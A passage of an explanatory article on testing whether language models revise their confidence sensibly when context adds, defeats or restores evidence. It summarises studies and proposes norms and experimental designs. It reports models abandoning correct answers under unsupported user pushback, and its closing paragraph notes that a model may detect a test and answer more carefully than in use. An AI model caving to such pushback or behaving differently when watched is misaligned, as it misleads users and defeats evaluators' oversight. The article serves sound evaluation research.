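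The added text also made the model less likely to check its work. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning written with irrelevant text in the context, again cut off the end, and let the model continue. With the added text, the model stopped within the next 64 tokens 46% of the time, compared with 21% without it, and used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. The model didn't seem to treat the Shakespeare text as evidence. In the reasoning the researchers read, it briefly noted that the text was irrelevant and moved on.

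Forcing another check recovered some of the lost accuracy. Gemma 4 31B scored 72.7% on the olympiad problems alone and 67.0% when they followed the Shakespeare text. When Rodionov and colleagues added a sentence telling it to check everything again, it scored 68.3% with the irrelevant text still present and 71.8% with it removed. Asking for more effort at the start lengthened the reasoning by similar proportions with and without the Shakespeare, so the gap in length remained. Further training on examples with irrelevant text restored the length of a smaller model's reasoning but didn't fully restore its accuracy.

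The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of presenting the text, so it is hard to say why confidence fell in one and rose in the other. Neither change is justified. The rise is probably more dangerous for users, because they get no warning when a model stops checking its work while becoming more confident. A test that measures only reversals would not detect this rise in confidence.

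### Where irrelevant text does its damage

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced part of the damage from irrelevant text to a few components inside models. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. This cuts the odds of "Berlin" against any token whose score stayed the same to about a third of what they were. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, which cuts those odds to a tenth.

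Kukreja and colleagues studied attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and gave the right answer less support than before. These heads had shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text. As a result, they promoted words related to computers, but this did almost nothing to suppress "Berlin" directly. "Berlin" lost support mainly because the heads passed on less information from the question.

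They then blocked about ten of these heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from carrying information from the context to the position where the model produces its next token. They tested four models on maths problems containing irrelevant facts, questions with extra Wikipedia paragraphs, and medical questions with extra abstracts. Across four such tasks, blocking the heads restored an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant text, ranging from 48.5% to 63.3%. Kukreja and colleagues had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, so the same heads evidently do similar damage on very different tasks.

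This result suggests that the loss of accuracy is more like interference than a judgement about the evidence. If the model were weighing the irrelevant text as evidence, the heads responsible for the loss should be the ones it uses to read useful evidence. The two groups were largely different, and blocking the harmful heads preserved most of the benefit of useful context. When Kukreja and colleagues blocked twenty heads, including some that also read useful evidence, the recovery fell to 30.5%.

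The explanation is incomplete, since 43% of the loss remained. The four models had about 7 to 8 billion parameters and no training as assistants. The experiments measured accuracy and token scores, not stated confidence. The method also can't detect irrelevant text, so someone has to specify which part of the prompt is context.

### When a user's disagreement is evidence

Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer, and the user replies that it is wrong without giving a reason. The reply is a higher-order defeater if the user is more likely to object to wrong answers than to right ones. If the user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the objection has a likelihood ratio of 10/60. The odds that the answer is right fall from 9 to 1.5, so the model's confidence should fall to 60%. If the user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question carries no information and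 confidence should stay at 90%. An objection that includes an argument is different because the model can check the argument.

Models often give disagreement more weight than it deserves. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice they attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. They had invented the adviser, so they could control whether it agreed. In some versions of the second prompt, they also hid the model's first answer, so it had to choose without knowing what it had said before.

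When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes's rule prescribes. Supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far, which is nearly right. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight.

The same fault appears in how readily Gemma switched answers. With two options, and an adviser whose errors are independent of the reader's, a coherent reader should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reader's confidence in their own answer.

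| Adviser's accuracy | Highest confidence at which switching is coherent | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin flip, yet Gemma usually adopted the adviser's answer when Gemma's own confidence was below 0.77. Random variation in Gemma's answers can't explain this, because a model that ignored the advice would still choose its more probable answer most of the time. If a 70% adviser were more accurate than usual on easy questions, where Gemma is also more confident, some of the larger updates would be justified, but so would giving extra weight to supporting advice, which Gemma barely did.

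The interpretation of these drops also depends on how confidence is measured. Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities, adjusted to be roughly calibrated. Kumaran (2026) concludes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that token probabilities track the evidence for an answer and its correctness, while stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to it. If this is right, a drop in stated confidence after a user objects may mean the model has become less willing to commit, even if its assessment of the evidence has hardly changed.

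### Pushback when the evidence is in the context

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether documents in the context protect a model from unsupported objections. It uses 770 claims from US government reports on climate change. The reports' authors had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low, and the models had to pick the right rating. The context contained either the claim alone or the claim with up to three additions, made in this order: a description of the evidence, the gaps in the research, and the authors' explanation of their rating. In one version of the prompt, the user said that several researchers disagreed with the correct rating.

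The table gives the percentage of ratings that four of the 19 models got right under this appeal to authority.

| Context | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 26.9 | 28.3 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Evidence added | 16.6 | 24.0 | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Research gaps added | 11.7 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 29.2 |
| Authors' explanation added | 47.3 | 49.6 | 58.6 | 56.5 |

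These figures measure accuracy, not confidence, but they show that more evidence can make a model more likely to give in to pushback. Gemma's fall from 16.6% to 11.7% is partly understandable, because gaps in the research are a reason to choose a lower rating and seem to support the researchers whom the user cites. The reports' authors had already taken these gaps into account, but the prompt did not yet include their explanation. The earlier fall, from 26.9% to 16.6%, is harder to justify because the added text described the evidence behind the claim. Mistral and Qwen improved greatly at the same step, so a longer prompt doesn't necessarily cause such a fall.

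The recovery to 47.3% is less impressive than it looks. The authors' explanation describes their confidence in the same standard terms as the answer options, so the model mostly had to copy the rating from the text. Always answering "high" would have scored 53.9%. The prompts may exaggerate how far the models' judgements changed, because the user's message ended with "Please rate it accordingly". A model could take that as an instruction to give the user's rating, even if its own assessment differed.

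The type of pressure also matters. With only the claim in the context, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.8% without pressure, 28.3% after the appeal to authority, and 14.7% after a sceptical challenge that asked whether it was sure but cited no researchers. A test with only one kind of objection can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

A model that gives in to pushback may also be confident in its new answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second message tried to persuade Llama-3.1-8B to change its answers to quiz questions. The model changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Its calibration error rose by about 20, 14 and 10 percentage points on three sets of questions, and its confidence was too high for its new accuracy. Among conversations in which confidence rose after the message,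 an average of 23.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one. In these conversations, confidence in the original answer fell sharply, but a user who saw only the confidence in the current answer would have seen it rise.

The researchers reduced this error by training a small separate network to estimate confidence from the language model's internal activations. On one set of questions, it lowered Llama's calibration error after the persuasive message from 26.4% to 2.3%, which shows that the activations contained useful information about whether the answer was right. But how confident a model should be after an objection depends on how often such objections are correct, so an estimator that works for misleading messages may need retraining for users who usually spot real mistakes.

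### Too responsive to advice, too slow to use facts

Overreaction to disagreement seems to conflict with the results for GPT-5.1, which usually kept its answer after reading a fact that undermined it. The latitude experiment suggests how both can happen. When Gemma could see its own first answer, its confidence in that answer was 0.21 higher on average, though the answer gave it no new information. Opposing advice then changed its choice 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden.

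When Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one in an easy task, Gemma usually corrected the mistake, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. When they attributed the visible answer to a different language model, seeing it no longer made Gemma less likely to change its choice. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

So models may have two opposing faults, a tendency to stick too firmly to their visible answer and a tendency to overreact to explicit opposition. An objection triggers both, and the second is often stronger. A fact about an exception to a rule may trigger only the first, because the model has to work out for itself that the fact undermines its answer. This would explain how a model could abandon a correct answer when a user merely disagrees and keep a wrong one when a document removes its support.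 It remains a hypothesis, since the evidence for the two faults comes from different models and tasks.

Training may contribute to the overreaction, because developers train assistants to produce responses that people prefer, and this can make them too deferential. But Kumaran and colleagues point out that deference alone would also lead a model to give too much weight to advice that agrees with it, and Gemma hardly did this.

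The parcel example can test for both faults directly. Suppose a model has read the log entry and given 0.90 confidence that the parcel arrived. One conversation then adds the notice that software filled in the log, and another instead adds "I don't think it arrived" from a user who says this about every parcel. Confidence should fall to 0.50 after the notice and stay at 0.90 after the user's remark. A model with both faults would stay near 0.90 after the notice and fall to around 0.50 after the remark.

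## How to tell a justified reversal from a flaw

When a model's confidence in an answer rises and then falls, a tester can check the fall against seven norms. Coherence requires two of them, so a model that breaks either has made a mistake whatever the right answer is. The other five are presumptions or rules of defeasible logic, and a model may have a good reason to break them.

| Norm | Standing | Comparison | What a failure means |
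|---|---|---|---|
| Order and format make no difference | Presumption; fails if the order or layout is itself a clue | Same items in another order or layout | The model responds to presentation |
| Irrelevant text makes no difference | Coherence requires it if the tester picks the text at random | A random passage in place of the newest item | The model reacts to any addition |
| An undercutter removes the support it attacks and no more | Presumption; fails for partial and hybrid defeaters | Evidence plus undercutter against undercutter alone | Too high: the model missed the defeater. Too low: it took the defeater as contrary evidence |
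| Defeating a defeater restores the conclusion | Rule of defeasible logic | Before the defeater against after the correction | The defeater still has an effect, or the model misread the correction |
| Withdrawing one support leaves the others standing | Rule of defeasible logic | Support withdrawn against support never supplied | The model counts lost support as contrary evidence |
| A large fall needs surprising news | Coherence requires it | Size of the fall against the probability the model gave the news beforehand | At least one of the model's probabilities is wrong |
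| Confidence matches accuracy in every evidence state | Presumption; a coherent model with wrong base rates fails it | Average confidence against accuracy in each state, over many questions | The model misjudges what this kind of evidence is worth |

A tester can check the first six on a single question. A model that gave 0.50 in every state would pass all six, so the tester must also confirm that the supporting evidence raises confidence.

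### Measuring confidence in every combination

A tester can get most of these comparisons from one experiment. They pick a few items of evidence, such as the log entry, the notice about the software and a later correction, and measure the model's confidence with every subset of them, each in a fresh conversation. Every item has to make sense on its own, so the correction can't begin "Ignore our last message".

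The question should concern the same statement every time, such as "the parcel arrived on Monday", rather than whichever answer the model gives. Token probabilities tend to be higher for an answer in the setting that produced it. Kim and Kang compared two answers a model gave to the same question under different instructions. After the first instruction, the answer produced under it scored 0.187 higher than the other. After the question alone, the scores differed by only 0.008.

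*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested nearly the full design with two documents. It asked six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions. For each question, it used one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. The table shows averages across the models.

| Pages in the context | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
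| Correct page | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Correct page, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Incorrect page, then correct | 71.4% | 0.168 |

Swapping the two pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Random sampling can't explain this, because Han and colleagues took the answers directly from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The order gave no information about the correct answer, so the models violated the first norm. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports a similar effect, finding that models were less likely to abandon a belief when the evidence confirming it came first.

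The calibration error of 0.456 is harder to interpret. A model given one page can't tell whether it is the correct one unless the content gives it away, so the two single-page rows largely describe one evidence state. If half of such pages were wrong, these models would be right about 67% of the time in that state, and their confidence should match that figure. Testers who check calibration in each evidence state should therefore define the states by what the model can see.

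Igoe and colleagues tested how pieces of evidence combine by measuring the effects of a supporting result and a matching refuting result in log-odds, first separately and then together. They expected the joint effect to equal the sum of the separate effects. For Qwen3 without thinking, the two differed by a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. Training with a reward for low squared error reduced this factor to less than 1.3. The sum rule is a useful default for independent results, but it should not hold when one piece of evidence is a defeater.

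### Noise, controls and cost

A model's stated confidence also changes for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held 99 trivia answers fixed for each of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and used three equivalent wordings to ask for the probability that each answer was correct. Rewording the question changed the stated probability by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and by at least 0.2 in 4% to 9% of cases. The study is small, but it shows that a single fall of 0.2 after a model reads a document may be unrelated to the document.

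The tester should therefore use several wordings, keep the same ones in every evidence state, and compare states within each wording, so that any constant effect of the wording cancels. Repeating each call shows how much noise remains. If readings in one state have a standard deviation of 0.08 and independent errors, the average of 15 readings has a standard error of about 0.02, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.03. A reading of 0.88 when 0.90 was expected is then within the noise, but 0.20 when 0.50 was expected is a real discrepancy.

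To control for the effect of adding text, the design also needs an irrelevant passage about as long as the notice. Leaving an item out also shortens the context and moves the later text, as Bouke (2026) notes in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*. The tester can check whether these changes affect the answer by sometimes filling the gap with neutral text.

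A set of n items has 2 to the power n subsets, which is 8 for three items and 1,024 for ten. With three items, four of the subsets contain more than one item, and testing two orders of each of those brings the total to 12 arrangements. Running each arrangement five times in each of three wordings takes 180 calls for one question, before any controls.

For longer lists, a smaller selection consists of no evidence, each item alone, all the items, every set that leaves out one item, and each set formed as the items arrived, which makes 29 subsets for ten items. This selection can miss a defeater that affects only one other item, because it may never include that pair by itself, so the tester should add any pair that looks connected. Bouke's method takes even less computation. To find sentences in an answer that the documents don't support, it recalculates their probability with all the documents,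 with none, and with each of the n parts removed in turn, which takes n + 2 passes.

### A worked example

The readings in this example are invented, and each is an average of 15. A tester gives a model the parcel problem, including how many parcels had automatic entries and how many of those arrived. According to the correction, any announcement about automatic entries concerns another depot and is irrelevant to this log.

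| Other evidence | Due | Measured | Due with correction | Measured with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Log entry | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Notice | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log entry and notice | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Without the correction, three of the four readings are close to their targets. The model uses the log properly and doesn't treat the notice alone as evidence against delivery. But when it has both, its confidence falls to 0.20 instead of stopping near 0.50. Once the notice is in the context, adding the log entry lowers confidence from 0.52 to 0.20, as though an automatic entry were a sign that the parcel is missing.

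That would be sensible if software mostly filled in entries for parcels that never came. The prompt rules this out by stating that ten of the twenty parcels with automatic entries arrived. Without those figures, the tester would have to ask the model, in a separate conversation, what share of such parcels arrive. An answer of one half would contradict the 0.20, while one fifth would mean the model had reasoned consistently from a doubtful assumption.

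Suppose the model, shown only the log, also gives a probability of 0.20 that software wrote the entry. The limit on a single fall then means its confidence could coherently drop from 0.88 to no lower than 0.40, so its final confidence of 0.20 fails this check too. However, the check is fragile when confidence starts high. If the first reading had been 0.84, the limit would have been 0.20 and the model would have passed. The stated counts are much stronger evidence for the diagnosis.

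Two more readings rule out simpler explanations. When an irrelevant passage replaces the notice, the model gives 0.87, so its confidence doesn't fall whenever text is added. When the notice comes before the log, the model gives 0.22, so the order doesn't explain the drop.

The model makes another error after the correction. Its confidence rises by 0.42, from 0.20 to 0.62, when it should have risen by 0.40, from 0.50 to 0.90. A tester who scored only the change would pass the model, although its final confidence is 0.28 too low. The shortfall comes mostly from the notice, because the model's confidence is 0.86 when it sees only the log and the correction. Adding the notice to them should change nothing, but it cuts the model's odds of delivery to about a quarter.

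The tester could next ask the model to list which statements still hold before it answers. If its confidence then rises to about 0.90, the model can take the correction into account but doesn't do so fully when it answers immediately.

If the reading for the notice alone were 0.20, the diagnosis would be different. It would mean that the model treated the notice itself as bad news, and the remedy would be to tell the model why the firm made the announcement.

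### Why one score per document misleads

Many tools summarise the influence of each document or sentence in a single score. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, which later studies still use for comparison. It removes random sets of sentences from the context and records how probable the model's original response is each time. It then converts these probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear model with one weight per sentence, which serves as that sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, so relatively few removals are enough. One example needed 32 for a context of 98 sentences.

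In a linear model, an item has the same effect whatever else is in the context. In log-odds, this is exactly right for independent evidence such as the log and the door camera, but not for a defeater, whose whole effect depends on other evidence.

In the eight-day example, a missing car and a missing bicycle each suggest that Ana is at work, but together they rule it out. Removing either clue when both are present raises the credence from 0 to 2/3, so each misleadingly looks like evidence that Ana is not at work. Fitting one weight per clue to all four credences doesn't fix this, since both weights come out at −0.25.

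| Clues | Actual credence | Fitted credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Either one alone | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The fitted line is wrong by 0.21 in every state, and it shows the credence falling where a single clue raises it. (This fit uses plain credences because the log-odds of 0 are infinite.) The scores are true of the full context, where each clue does lower the credence. They mislead only someone who takes them to show what each clue supports by itself.

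The four readings allow a better measure, which compares the joint effect of two items with their separate effects:

interaction = (odds with both × odds with neither) / (odds with the first alone × odds with the second alone)

The measure is 1 for independent evidence, such as the log and the camera. It should be 1/9 for the log and the notice, but it is about 1/32 for the model in the worked example, so the two items interact far too strongly in that model. The readings themselves are still needed, because the measure is also 1/9 for the log and a tracking page that copies it, even though the page shouldn't lower confidence at all.

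Copies of a fact can also make removal tests misleading. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied long documents that repeat a fact, for instance in a chart and again in a sentence. It tested four models on questions where a copy was in the context. When the researchers hid the passage that the benchmark listed as the evidence, between 76% and 94% of correct answers stayed correct. When they hid every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. ContextCite split the credit among the copies, so the listed passage scored about a third as high as passages without copies. These results come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the difference is large.

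This matters for the norm about surviving support because a model that keeps its answer after the courier's log disappears may have relied on the porter's log, or it may have used neither. Removing both logs shows whether the answer depends on them at all. Yuan and colleagues point out that even this test can't show which log the model used.

What a model learned in training can make a passage unnecessary in the same way. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared the scores four methods gave to passages before and after a model trained on some of the same material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the passage rankings before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage supports an answer whether or not the model has memorised it. Cohen-Wang and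 colleagues instead want a method to give passages no credit when the model answers from memory.

It is reasonable to test both whether a passage is sufficient, by giving the model that passage alone, and whether it is necessary, by removing it from the full context. In one of Trinh and colleagues' tests, the top-ranked passage alone recovered 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing it lost only 6% of that gain. Measuring the model's confidence with every subset of passages shows both results without combining them into one score.

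### Scoring conflict between documents

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's response into short claims and uses a language model to label whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. One score is the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. The other is the share of a claim's relevant documents that contradict it, averaged over the claims. On 2,293 test items, the labels correctly identified whether a claim faced conflicting evidence 93.5% of the time.

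The labels can improve answers. When Liu and colleagues told four models about the conflicts and let them answer again, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points higher than with a general instruction to pay attention to the evidence.

For judging reversals, though, the method covers only rebutting evidence. The log supports a response's claim that the parcel arrived and the camera contradicts it, so the ratio is 1/2. The software notice neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so it should count as irrelevant. The ratio with the log and the notice is then 0, and a model that ignored the notice would get a perfect score.

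The ratio also treats all sources equally. Adding the tracking page, which copies the log, to the log and the camera lowers the ratio from 1/2 to 1/3, although the case for delivery is no stronger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe a model that correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only its import and sale are banned. The model then switched to the wrong answer because several retrieved documents stated that chewing it is illegal.

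### When the comparisons can't settle the matter

Testers rarely know the likelihoods outside invented examples, so they may be unable to say how confident the model should be after the notice. In that case, they can only check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another.

People may also disagree about what kind of defeater a document contains, and answer keys can be unreliable. Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors made by their labelling method and traced 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the test data. A safer test is whether a reading fails under every plausible label. In the worked example, the model's readings fail even if the notice is treated as a hybrid defeater. A hybrid would make about 0.25 the right level with the log present, but it would also lower confidence without the log, and the model gave 0.52 there.

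Different ways of measuring confidence may give different verdicts. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, switching to a percentage scale changed the gaps between stated confidence and the other measures by less than 0.10 for four of five models, so much larger disagreements probably reflect the type of measure rather than its wording. Agreement among samples can also miss errors. Meyer and colleagues found that four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers matched all three extra samples, so a model can keep repeating an answer that the evidence has undermined. A tester should run the whole design separately for each measure and give most weight to the one that users see or that software acts on.

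A model may also detect that it is being tested. It could then infer that someone planted the notice to see whether its confidence would fall, or answer more carefully than it would for a customer. Using separate conversations keeps the model from seeing the near-identical prompts side by side. The tester can also place the log and the notice in ordinary correspondence and compare the readings with those from the bare version. If they differ, the readings from the correspondence are a better guide to how the model behaves in use, although the model may have detected that version as a test too.
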